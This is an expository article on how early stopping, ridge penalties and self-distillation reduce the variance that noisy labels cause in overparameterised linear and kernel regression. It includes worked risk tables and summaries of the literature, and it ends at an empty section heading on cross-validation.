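# Early stopping, ridge regression and self-distillation as ways to reduce the variance caused by noisy labels

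## Why noisy labels harm models that can fit anything

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each pairing an input with a label, and then uses the model to predict the labels of new inputs. The input might be a photograph and the label the animal in it, or the input might be a house's measurements and the label its price. Labels are rarely perfect, since an annotator may pick the wrong animal, or two houses with identical measurements may sell for different prices. Label noise is the part of the training labels that the inputs do not determine, whether a random error in a number or a wrong class.

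A model with few parameters cannot fit such errors closely, but an overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training label exactly. Modern neural networks are usually overparameterised. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which standard networks reached zero training error on labels that the experimenters had replaced with random ones. Fitting every training label, including the noise, is called interpolation. If the noise in the labels were different, an interpolating model would make different predictions.

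Three common procedures weaken that dependence on the noise: stopping training early, penalising large weights (ridge regression), and retraining a model on its own predictions (self-distillation). Each also introduces a systematic error. We start with linear regression because both effects have exact formulas there.

### Many exact fits, and the one that gradient descent finds

A straight-line fit predicts a number from one input by multiplying the input by a slope. (An intercept adds nothing here, since one can subtract the averages first.) Linear regression does the same with p inputs at once: it multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the labels of n training examples follow

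y = Xβ + ε,

where X is the table of inputs with one row per example, β is the true weight vector, and ε is the label noise, drawn independently for each example with mean zero and variance σ². Least squares looks for the weights w that make the average squared gap between Xw and y as small as possible.

Infinitely many lines pass through a single point because a line has two unknowns, its slope and intercept, and the point gives only one equation. Similarly, fitting a linear model exactly to n examples means solving n equations in p unknown weights. If p exceeds n and no example's input is a linear combination of the others, the exact fits form a space of dimension p − n. The true weights β are almost never among them, because their predictions Xβ differ from the labels by exactly the noise.

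A single training example with inputs (2, 1) and label 5 can be fit exactly by many pairs of weights, including (0, 5), (2.5, 0) and (2, 1). Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest, reaches (2, 1) if it starts from zero. Each step adds a multiple of the input (2, 1) to the weights, so they stay on the line through zero and (2, 1), which contains only one exact fit.

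The same argument holds for any number of examples. If the weights start at zero, they stay within the span of the training inputs, because every gradient step adds a combination of those inputs. Two exact fits can differ only by a vector perpendicular to every training input, since only such a vector leaves the training predictions unchanged. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding such a vector to the fit inside the span can only lengthen it. Gradient descent from zero therefore converges to the exact fit with the shortest weight vector, which Hastie and colleagues prove for any sufficiently small step size.

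Which exact fit training finds depends on the optimiser. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, point out that Adam, which is widely used to train neural networks, favours in various regimes the exact fit whose largest single weight is smallest. The choice among exact fits can affect prediction considerably. They prove that, for one simple family of inputs, the predictions of the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights get worse without limit as the sample grows.

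### Where the noise goes

If we redrew the label noise many times, keeping the training inputs fixed, and refit the model after each draw, we would get a collection of fits. Bias is the error of the average fit, and variance is the spread of the fits around that average. We want a low excess risk, which is the expected squared error on new inputs beyond the noise that no model can remove. It is the sum of a bias part and a variance part.

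The source of the variance is easier to see after a change of coordinates. The matrix X'X/n (X' is X with rows and columns exchanged) describes how the training inputs vary, individually and together. Its eigenvectors are p mutually perpendicular directions in input space. The mean square of the inputs along each eigen-direction is the corresponding eigenvalue, s. The inputs' coordinates along different eigen-directions are uncorrelated over the training set, so the regression splits into separate straight-line fits, one per direction.

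Consider one direction with s > 0. Write z for an example's coordinate along it and b for the true coefficient, that is, the component of β in that direction. The least-squares slope is the average of z·y divided by the average of z², which is s. Substituting the model for y gives

estimate = b + (average of z·ε) / s.

The average of z·ε has mean zero, so least squares is unbiased in this direction. Its variance is σ²s/n. Dividing by s² and writing v for σ²/n leaves a variance of

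v/s.

With 100 examples and noise variance 1, v is 0.01. The estimate along a direction with s = 1 then has a variance of 0.01, and along one with s = 0.001 it has a variance of 10. Similarly, when you draw a line through points that are very close together, a small vertical error in one of them can change the slope a lot. Least squares fits the weak directions as fully as the strong ones, despite their higher variance.

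If a direction has s = 0, the training inputs do not vary along it, so the labels give no information about its coefficient. The shortest exact fit sets that coefficient to zero, which adds no variance but leaves an error of b² regardless of the noise. An overparameterised linear model has at least p − n such directions.

### The spectral filter and its risk

Since the damage depends on s, a natural fix is to scale the least-squares coefficient in each direction by a factor g(s), called the spectral filter. In *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*, Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026) require only that g(0) = 0, and call g a shrinkage filter when it stays between 0 and 1. Plain least squares has g = 1 wherever s is positive, while principal component regression has g = 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Some training methods are not spectral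 filters, including Adam and stochastic gradient descent that passes through the data one example at a time.

The error of any filter takes two lines to work out. The filtered estimate is g times b plus g times the noise term, so it misses the truth by

−(1 − g)·b + g·(noise term).

The noise term has mean zero and variance v/s. Squaring, averaging over the noise and summing over directions gives

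expected squared error = Σ [ (1 − g)²·b² + v·g²/s ].

The first term in the bracket is squared bias and the second is variance. Where s = 0, the variance term is zero and the bias term is b², because g(0) = 0. No choice of filter changes that, so none of the three procedures can learn anything in those directions. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, state the formula for the ridge regression and early stopping filters.

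The table works out the bracket for a single direction with b = 0.5 and v = 0.01.

| Eigenvalue s | g = 1 (least squares) | g = 0.2 | g = 0 (ignore the direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 10.00 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

At s = 0.01, keeping a fifth of the coefficient gives a smaller error than either keeping all of it or dropping it. At s = 1, keeping a fifth makes the error sixteen times larger than keeping all of it. So for coefficients of similar size, a filter should be close to 1 where the inputs vary a lot and fall towards 0 where they hardly vary.

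The formula measures error in the coefficients, which equals the excess risk only if new inputs vary equally, with unit variance, in all directions. If new inputs instead vary exactly as the training inputs did, each bracket is multiplied by s, which gives s·(1 − g)²·b² + v·g², the version that Kim and colleagues derive for fixed inputs. Unfiltered least squares then has the same error, v, in every direction with s > 0. The noise still distorts the coefficients of weak directions the most, but those coefficients have little effect on predictions. The general case lies between these two and is more complicated, because the eigen-directions of the sample differ from those of the population and the bias terms of different directions mix.

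A small s therefore does harm mainly when the training sample understates how much new inputs will vary. This happens by chance even when the inputs have the same variance in every direction. Suppose that variance is 1 and there are 100 examples and 90 weights. By random matrix theory, the smallest eigenvalue of X'X/n is near (1 − √0.9)², or about 0.003, so the noise variance in that direction is about 380 times what it would be if the eigenvalue equaled its population value of 1.

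### Double descent and benign overfitting

Double descent is a pattern in which test error, plotted against the number of parameters, peaks near the point where exact fitting first becomes possible and then falls again. For inputs with unit variance in all directions, Hastie and colleagues calculate that the limiting variance of the shortest fit is σ²γ/(1 − γ) below γ = 1 and σ²/(γ − 1) above it, where γ = p/n. With σ² = 1, the variance is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 1.1, and 1 again at γ = 2. It peaks because the smallest non-zero eigenvalue shrinks to zero at γ = 1 and then grows again. Above γ = 1, bias rises because a share 1 − 1/γ of the squared length of β falls in directions with s = 0, and in this simplest model the lowest error is still below γ = 1. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* shows the peak for ordinary linear regression on three real datasets, including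 one of California house prices. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) reports that in neural networks the peak also appears as training time or dataset size varies, and that label noise amplifies it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that one should no longer expect a peak with early stopping.

Benign overfitting is an exact fit to noisy labels that still predicts nearly as well as the best possible model. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed when the exact fit with the smallest norm is benign. With n examples and noise variance σ², the fit's variance is, up to constants, σ²(k/n + n/R), where k counts the strongly varying directions and R is the effective number of weak ones (their actual number, if they all vary equally). Both fractions are small when there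 are far fewer strong directions than examples and effectively far more weak ones, so that the fit can spread the noise over directions that matter little for prediction.

Whether a model interpolates its training labels is therefore a poor guide to how much label noise harms it. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five learners on 4,096 examples with about 15% of the labels flipped at random. All five fitted the training labels almost perfectly. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an error rate on new inputs only 0.5 percentage points above that of the best possible rule. A single full-depth tree was 13.1 points above it, and a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example was 12.5 points above. Nikolaou classes that last rule as tempered overfitting, where the excess error settles at a fixed level instead of vanishing,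 and reserves "catastrophic" for interpolators that fail completely. Reducing variance can help most in the tempered and catastrophic cases.

### From linear models to kernels

The same algebra works if the linear model is fitted to a long list of fixed features computed from each input, such as squares and products, instead of to the raw inputs. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns the inner product of their feature lists, which roughly measures how similar the inputs are. The fitted prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, so a computer never has to compute the features themselves, and there can be infinitely many of them. Eigen-directions and filters also apply to kernel models, and *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) treats the kernel versions of ridge regression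 and gradient descent in one such framework.

Kernels also provide the link to neural networks. Some very wide networks move so little from their random starting weights during training that a linear approximation around those weights describes them well. In this kernel regime, the features are the sensitivities of the network's output to each weight, and training hardly changes them. Hastie and colleagues limit the correspondence to this regime because most networks learn their features while they learn to predict, which could change how an interpolating model behaves.

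### The three procedures

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the training error, where λ is a constant. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero, proportionally most in the directions where the inputs vary least.

Early stopping ends gradient descent before it converges, without changing the training error being minimized. When the weights start at zero, gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most, so at the stopping time t the weights along the directions of least variation have barely moved.

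Self-distillation trains a teacher and then a student of the same form on the same inputs. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) analyses a version in which the student's loss puts a mixing weight ξ on the teacher's predictions and 1 − ξ on the original labels. At ξ = 1, which is pure distillation, the original labels affect the student only through the teacher.

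## How a ridge penalty reduces variance

Ridge regression picks the weights w that minimise

(1/n)·‖y − Xw‖² + λ·‖w‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries. The gradient is zero where (X'X/n + λI)w = X'y/n, with I the identity matrix. Along one eigen-direction, X'X/n simply multiplies by s, so the coefficient there is the average of z·y divided by s + λ. Least squares divides the same average by s. The ridge coefficient is therefore the least-squares coefficient times

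r = s/(s + λ),

and this is the ridge filter. It equals one half where s = λ, approaches 1 for much larger s and approaches 0 for much smaller s. Setting g = r in the general risk formula gives

expected squared error = Σ [ λ²b²/(s + λ)² + v·s/(s + λ)² ].

As s shrinks, the least-squares variance v/s grows without bound, but the ridge variance rises to a maximum of v/(4λ) at s = λ and then falls. The penalty also raises the squared bias, which approaches b² in the weak directions. The table repeats the earlier example (b = 0.5, v = 0.01) with λ = 0.04.

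| Eigenvalue s | Filter r | Squared bias | Variance | Ridge total | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.238 | 0.006 | 0.244 | 10.00 |

If the labels contain any noise, a small enough penalty always lowers this sum. For small λ, the squared bias is about λ²b²/s², so its slope at λ = 0 is zero, while the slope of the variance there is −2v/s².

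### The best penalty for an isotropic signal

The value 0.04 in the table was not arbitrary. Minimising the bracket (1 − g)²b² + v·g²/s over g, for a single direction, gives

g = b²/(b² + v/s) = s/(s + v/b²).

The best filter for one direction is therefore a ridge filter with λ = v/b², which here is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Directions with coefficients of different sizes need different penalties, but ridge regression applies the same penalty to all of them.

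That conflict disappears for an isotropic signal, meaning a true weight vector that favours no direction in advance. Suppose that β is random with mean zero, and that its p coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Write L² for its expected squared length. The average of b² is then L²/p in every direction, and one penalty suits them all:

λ* = v·p/L² = σ²·(p/n)/L².

The best penalty, λ*, grows with the noise and the number of weights per example, and shrinks as the signal gets stronger. At λ = λ*, the average error in each direction simplifies to v/(s + λ*).

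A Bayesian argument shows that no other method can improve on this average, at least when β and the noise are normally distributed. Given the data, the log-probability of a weight vector w is then, up to a constant,

−‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) − p·‖w‖²/(2L²).

Multiplying by −2σ²/n turns this into the ridge objective with penalty λ*, so the ridge solution is the most probable weight vector. The distribution is normal, so its peak is also its mean, and the mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate. For the same reason, the ridge prediction for a new input has the lowest expected squared error, whatever distribution the new inputs come from. Ali and colleagues use this argument to show that λ* minimises the average prediction error. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, confirm that λ* is still the best penalty when new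 inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs.

Without normality, a nonlinear method may do better than tuned ridge, for example if most coordinates of β are exactly zero. But the average error of any method that is linear in the labels depends only on means and variances, so tuned ridge still does at least as well as every such method, including every spectral filter with settings fixed in advance. *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) accordingly uses tuned ridge as the benchmark for gradient descent.

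In practice nobody knows σ² or L². Stark and Steinberger estimate both from the training data. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. Hastie and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large n and p, cross-validation that leaves out one example at a time finds a penalty that performs as well as the best one.

### Weak directions as a built-in penalty

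An overparameterised model shrinks its coefficients even at λ = 0. Suppose a model has some useful inputs X, and we add a very large number of weak random inputs whose variances sum to κ. The model can then fit every label exactly.

With enough weak inputs, each training example has its own nearly unique pattern of them. The weak inputs can therefore absorb any residual y − Xw that the useful ones leave. Doing so takes weights of squared length about ‖y − Xw‖²/κ, so the shortest exact fit minimises

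‖w‖² + ‖y − Xw‖²/κ.

Multiplying by κ/n turns this into the ridge objective with λ = κ/n. Exact interpolation with the weak inputs thus gives the useful inputs the same weights as ridge regression on the useful inputs alone. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, prove this equivalence as the number of weak inputs goes to infinity, and show that the predictions of the full model, including the weak inputs, also converge to the ridge predictions. In their simulation with 64 examples and 50 useful inputs, about 200 weak inputs were enough to come very close to the limit.

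Real data do not come sorted into useful and random inputs, but a risk bound by Tsigler and Bartlett (2023) covers general covariances. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, state it as follows. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along the eigen-directions of the population, and let bᵢ be the true coefficients there. The effective penalty is

λ̃ = λ + (μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …)/n,

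where the cut-off k is the smallest number for which this sum is at least a constant times μₖ₊₁. The first k directions count as strong and the rest as the tail. If k is at most a small fraction of n, then with high probability the excess risk is at most a constant times

λ̃²·Σ_strong bᵢ²/μᵢ + Σ_tail μᵢbᵢ² + σ²·D/n, with D = k + Σ_tail μᵢ²/λ̃².

Each term is what a ridge filter with penalty λ̃ would produce. In a strong direction, the filter misses about λ̃/μᵢ of the coefficient. Squaring the missing part and multiplying by the direction's variance μᵢ gives the first term. In the tail, the filter is close to zero, so it loses nearly all of the signal, which gives the second term. The third term is the variance, which is proportional to the sum of the squared filter values. These are about 1 for each strong direction and (μᵢ/λ̃)² for each tail direction. At λ = 0, this term reduces to the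 variance formula for benign overfitting.

The bound requires inputs that are independent and light-tailed after rescaling. A lower bound of nearly the same form holds under an extra symmetry condition, so the three terms describe the actual risk up to constants.

Suppose we have 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 10,000 with variance 0.01, and the whole signal lies in the strong directions with squared length L². The tail variances sum to 100, so the effective penalty is 0.1 before we add anything. With all constants set to 1, the bound is 0.01·L² + 0.11·σ². Adding an explicit penalty of 0.1 doubles the effective penalty and changes the bound to 0.04·L² + 0.035·σ², which is lower only if σ² is greater than 0.4·L². With less noise, the built-in penalty is already strong enough that adding this one raises the bound.

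### Tuned ridge and double descent

A ridge penalty limits the variance that near-zero eigenvalues cause around p = n, so it can flatten the double-descent peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied normally distributed inputs with unit variance in each of 500 directions, ‖β‖ = 1 and σ = 0.5. The sample's eigen-directions are random in this setting, so for any fixed β the average of b² is the same in all of them. The best penalty is therefore again λ*, which here equals 125/n. The table gives the excess risk calculated from the large-sample formulas. Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1.

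| Examples n | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 450 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 550 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 to 450 examples triples the error, but with the best penalty the error keeps falling as examples are added. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in this kind of problem, the error at the best penalty never rises with n, for any β, dimension or noise level. At that penalty, the excess risk is the average of Σ σ²/(ns + 125), where the products ns are the eigenvalues of X'X. Adding an example can't lower any of those eigenvalues, so no term in the sum can grow. The error curve also has no peak when the penalty is above the best value.

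They prove a similar result for model size. If the model is given only a random projection of the inputs onto d dimensions, increasing d never makes a tuned ridge fit worse.

Their experiments go beyond these theorems. In one, the inputs had 15 directions with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and almost all the signal lay in the low-variance directions. Without a penalty, the error peaked near 15 examples and again at 30, while with a tuned penalty it fell steadily. Classifiers built on random features of clothing images behaved similarly, whether the number of examples or the number of features varied. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, tuned weight decay removed most of the peak.

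Even with tuning, more data can increase the error. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, only one of which is non-zero in each example. The common input always comes with the label 1, and the rare input with a label of +20 or −20 at random. The rare input's coefficient should be shrunk heavily and the common input's hardly at all, but ridge applies the same λ to both. The best achievable test error rises slightly, from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. Unlike in the standard model, the noise level in this problem depends on the input. For noise of constant variance and general covariances, Patil and colleagues prove that in the large-sample limit the error of tuned ridge never falls as p/n rises.

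Hastie and colleagues find that when inputs have equal variance, tuned ridge regression has lower error than the minimum-norm least-squares fit at every noise level and every ratio of inputs p to samples n. They also analyse a model that includes only some of the relevant inputs, so adding more lets it approximate the target better. In that setting, tuned ridge has its lowest error near p = n, where the unpenalised fit has its highest.

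### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Kobak and colleagues used the activity of 3,116 genes in 64 rats to predict ten clinical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly performed best in cross-validation. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements and nearly as good as the best for four others.

The built-in penalty can explain this. If the weak directions already shrink the coefficients too much, the best explicit penalty is negative. For a model with many weak inputs that carry no signal, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best explicit penalty as the penalty needed for the signal and noise, minus the penalty that the weak inputs supply.

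The earlier argument that a small positive penalty always helps does not rule this out, because it concerned errors in the coefficients, where each direction counts separately. For predictions, let u be a direction along which the population varies strongly. When p exceeds n, part of u usually lies outside the span of the training inputs, and the fit has no weight there. Its weights along u are then too small on the whole, so its predictions are too close to zero. A positive penalty shrinks the remaining weights and makes this worse immediately, so the bias no longer has zero slope at λ = 0. A negative penalty makes the filter s/(s + λ) larger than 1, and the enlarged weights partly make up for the missing ones. The variance also rises, and it grows without limit as −λ approaches the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

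In a simulation by Kobak and colleagues, all inputs were weakly correlated and had the same effect on the label, so β pointed along the direction of greatest variance. The signal's variance was ten times the noise variance. With 64 examples, the best penalty became negative above roughly 600 inputs, and with 1,000 inputs it was about −2.3 (−150 in their units, which are n times larger). By the rule λ = v/b², the strong direction needs a penalty of only about 0.16, but the other 999 directions already act like a penalty of about 15.6. A negative penalty can't cancel the whole difference, because the smallest sample eigenvalues of the weak directions are around 9.

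They found the same effect with 2,000 random features of handwritten digits and 64 training images, where the best penalty was about −1.25. This result is for the 80 of 100 training sets whose eigenvalues were well away from zero. In the other 20, the error became very large at some negative penalties, so a negative penalty is risky unless one checks the smallest eigenvalue first.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, work out the conditions in the limit where n and p grow in proportion. With p > n and almost no label noise, the sign of the best penalty depends on how the signal lines up with the inputs:

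- If the average squared coefficient is larger in directions with more variance, the best penalty is negative.
- If it is smaller in those directions, the best penalty is positive, even with no noise at all.

Noise raises the best penalty, because a larger λ always reduces variance, but the best λ can still be negative with a fair amount of noise. Suppose that p = 8n and that a quarter of the directions have five times the variance and five times the average squared coefficient of the rest. Wu and Xu's sufficient condition then guarantees that the best λ is negative as long as the noise variance is below about a sixth of the signal's variance. Shrinking more than this optimum does would increase the error, even though the labels are noisy.

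Patil and colleagues replace the strict ordering of directions with a weighted average, so the signal may lie partly in weak directions. In their example, half the signal lies along the strongest direction and half along the weakest, and the best penalty can still be negative when noise is low. If p < n, the best penalty is never negative when new data follow the same distribution as the training data, but it can be negative if the distribution changes. For example, when the true weights behind the new labels are twice those behind the training labels, a negative penalty helps by enlarging the fitted weights.

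The best λ can be negative partly because ridge regression uses the same λ in every direction. Wu and Xu study penalties with a separate weight for each eigenvector of the population covariance. The best weights are inversely proportional to the average squared coefficient in each direction, as in the single-direction rule λ = v/b². Rescaling the inputs to match these weights makes the signal isotropic, and the best λ is then positive whenever there is noise. Using such a penalty requires knowing how the signal is spread across directions, which is usually hard to estimate from the training data.

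## How early stopping acts like a ridge penalty

Stopping gradient descent early shrinks the least-squares coefficients, much as a ridge penalty does. Numerical analysts call gradient descent on least squares the Landweber iteration, after a 1951 paper, and in 1974 Strand stopped it early to solve equations whose solutions are very sensitive to errors in the data. In 1989, Morgan and Bourlard found early stopping effective for neural networks. In 2004, Friedman and Popescu used simulations to show that stopped fits resemble ridge fits, and in 2007 Yao and colleagues pointed out that stopped gradient descent is a spectral filter. Ali and colleagues later bounded how far the errors of early stopping and ridge regression can differ.

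### The filter of a stopped fit

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Take half the average squared error as the training loss (the half only sets the unit of time). Along an eigen-direction with eigenvalue s, let ŵ be the least-squares coefficient and w the current one. Gradient flow then moves w at the speed

dw/dt = s·(ŵ − w).

The gap between w and ŵ shrinks exponentially at rate s. Starting from w = 0, the solution is

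w(t) = (1 − exp(−ts))·ŵ,

so the filter at stopping time t is 1 − exp(−ts). A direction gets halfway to its final value at t = 0.69/s, which is 0.69 for s = 1 and 693 for s = 0.001.

Actual gradient descent takes steps of some size η. Each step closes a fraction ηs of the gap, so the filter after k steps is

1 − (1 − ηs)^k.

When ηs is small, this is close to the gradient-flow filter at t = ηk. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, allow the step size to change during training, which replaces the power with the product of the factors (1 − ηᵢs). If the step sizes shrink so fast that their sum is finite, part of every coefficient remains unlearned no matter how long training runs.

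### The penalty behind a stopped fit

When training stops early, the gradient of the training loss is not yet zero. For the stopped fit to be the minimum of some penalised loss, the gradient of the penalty has to cancel what remains. In one direction, the loss still pulls the coefficient up with strength s·exp(−ts)·ŵ, and a ridge penalty of size q would pull it down with strength q·w. Setting the two equal gives

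q = s/(exp(ts) − 1).

Ali and colleagues prove that only the stopped fit minimises the average squared error plus the sum of q·w² over the eigen-directions. For k steps of gradient descent with step size η, (1 − ηs)^(−k) replaces exp(ts) in the formula for q.

When ts is small, q is close to 1/t, and when ts is large, q is practically zero. So a stopped fit resembles ridge regression with λ = 1/t in weak directions and plain least squares in strong ones. No single λ reproduces the stopped fit unless all the positive eigenvalues are equal. The table repeats the earlier example (b = 0.5, v = 0.01), with t = 25 so that 1/t matches the ridge penalty of 0.04.

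| Eigenvalue s | Equivalent penalty q | Filter | Squared bias | Variance | Stopped total | Ridge total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.002 | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.22 | 0.152 | 0.049 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.02 | 0.238 | 0.006 | 0.244 | 0.244 |

The largest difference is at s = 0.1, where the stopped fit has much less bias than ridge but more variance.

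Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, use the same cancellation to measure penalties that are not written into the loss function. They compute the loss gradient of a trained model and look for the penalty whose gradient best cancels it. On least squares with early stopping, the estimate matches the quadratic penalty that theory predicts. A good match does not guarantee that the penalty would produce the same model, so they also suggest retraining with the estimated penalty and comparing the weights.

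Step sizes above 1/s make the coefficient overshoot. With ηs = 1.5, for example, the filter after one step is 1.5, which corresponds to a penalty of −s/3. Sonthalia and colleagues relate this to the negative ridge penalties that sometimes predict best. They also show that gradient descent could produce an exact ridge fit in a single step if it used a separate step size, 1/(s + λ), in each eigen-direction. Ordinary gradient descent uses the same step size in all of them.

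### A bound on the difference in error

At λ = 1/t, the error of the stopped fit is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge fit. The proof by Ali and colleagues needs two inequalities, which hold for every x ≥ 0:

exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) and 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985·x/(1 + x).

The first follows from exp(x) ≥ 1 + x. The second comes from numerically maximising the ratio of its two sides, which peaks near x = 1.8.

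Now set x = ts. With λ = 1/t, the ridge filter s/(s + λ) equals x/(1 + x), and the general risk formula gives these errors in one direction:

- stopped fit: b²·exp(−2x) + (v/s)·(1 − exp(−x))²
- ridge fit: b²/(1 + x)² + (v/s)·x²/(1 + x)²

The first inequality implies that the squared bias of the stopped fit is no larger than that of ridge, and the second implies that its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. Squared bias plus variance is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge in every direction, and so also when summed over all directions.

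This argument holds for any inputs, true weights and stopping time, and for any number of weights and examples. It applies to the error in the coefficients and to the error of predictions at the training inputs, which differs only in that each direction's error is multiplied by s.

Ali and colleagues prove the bound for new inputs with a different covariance only on average over signals β drawn from an isotropic distribution. Averaging removes the bias terms that mix different directions. Those terms remain when β is fixed, so the proof fails, and Ali and colleagues do not know whether the bound still holds.

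Early stopping does not always beat ridge at λ = 1/t. Ridge is the best possible estimate if the coefficients are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, so no other method can do better than it for every β. The same is true of a stopped fit if the variance in each direction is v/q. Since v/q is larger in strong directions, stopping suits signals concentrated there. In some problems, one method is clearly better than the other.

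### When both are tuned

For an isotropic signal, the best filter in each direction is s/(s + λ*), where λ* is the best ridge penalty. The gradient-flow filter starts at 0, rises past this value at time

t = ln(1 + s/λ*)/s,

and then continues towards 1. With λ* = 0.04, this time is 3.3 for s = 1, 12.5 for s = 0.1 and 24.7 for s = 0.001. It is always below 1/λ*, which is 25 here. Training beyond t = 1/λ* therefore raises the average error in every direction with s > 0, so some amount of early stopping always helps when the labels are noisy.

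No single stopping time is best for every direction, so tuned stopping can't beat tuned ridge on average. Ali and colleagues prove that its error is between 1 and 1.22 times that of tuned ridge, both for coefficients and for predictions, including predictions at new inputs. To get the upper limit, they stop at t = 1/λ* and show that the error in each direction is at most 1.2147 times ridge's. The best stopping time does at least as well, but there is no known closed formula for it. In the four-direction example, it is about 16 and gives a total error of 0.532, compared with 0.525 for tuned ridge.

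Simulations gave even smaller differences. With 500 examples, 1,000 uncorrelated normal inputs and a signal as strong as the noise, the lowest error along the gradient-flow path was 0.4% above the lowest ridge error. At λ = 1/t, the gradient-flow error was at most 1.22 times the ridge error over the whole path. When Ali and colleagues instead compared stopped and ridge fits whose weight vectors had the same norm, the errors differed by at most 0.5%. Their theory does not explain this close agreement.

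Sonthalia and colleagues extend the argument for stopping early to step sizes that change during training. The best ridge fit removes a share λ*/(s + λ*) of the coefficient in each direction. Stopping early helps on average if training would eventually leave a smaller share than this unlearned in each direction. Constant step sizes satisfy this condition, but step sizes that shrink very quickly may not. They also show that stopping early brings no benefit if the training loss already contains a ridge penalty of λ* or more, because the filter then never rises past its best value.

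### Choosing the stopping time from data

Like the best ridge penalty, the best stopping time depends on the unknown noise level and true weights. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) derives a stopping rule for kernel models that needs only the eigenvalues and an estimate of the noise variance. The rule compares upper bounds on the bias and variance of predictions at the training inputs.

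Suppose that β has length at most 1. Since s·exp(−2ts) never exceeds 1/(2et), where e ≈ 2.718, the squared bias is at most 1/(2et). The filter is at most 1 and at most ts, so the variance is at most v times the sum of min(1, ts) over all directions. The first limit falls as training continues and the second rises. The rule stops training just before

v·Σ min(1, ts) > 1/(4e²t).

A richer model has more large eigenvalues, so the left side grows faster and training stops sooner. For several standard families of functions, Raskutti and colleagues prove that this rule is minimax-optimal, meaning no method can lower the worst-case error within the family by more than a constant factor. If the kth largest eigenvalue falls like k^(−2ν), the error falls like (σ²/n)^(2ν/(2ν+1)).

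Raskutti and colleagues tested their stopping rule on a V-shaped function with 10 to 300 examples, averaging over 10,000 draws of the noise. With more than 50 examples, it predicted better than two alternatives. One stops when the error on a held-out half of the data starts to rise, which leaves only half the data for training. The other uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that corrects the training error for overfitting. But their rule assumes that the true function belongs to a known family, and they warn that the alternatives may work better when it does not.

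Choosing a ridge penalty by nearly the same criterion, with 1/λ in place of t, gives almost identical guarantees. Early stopping takes less computation to tune, because one run of gradient descent produces the fits for all stopping times. Each step takes on the order of n² operations, while solving a kernel ridge problem takes on the order of n³ for each penalty.

An older approach, the discrepancy principle, stops training when the training error falls to about the noise level. Averyanov (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, proves that a version of it is also minimax-optimal for several families of functions. *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) shows how to compute a stopping time for linear models before training starts, but the method works best when there are many more examples than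 weights.

### Which forms of cross-validation fail

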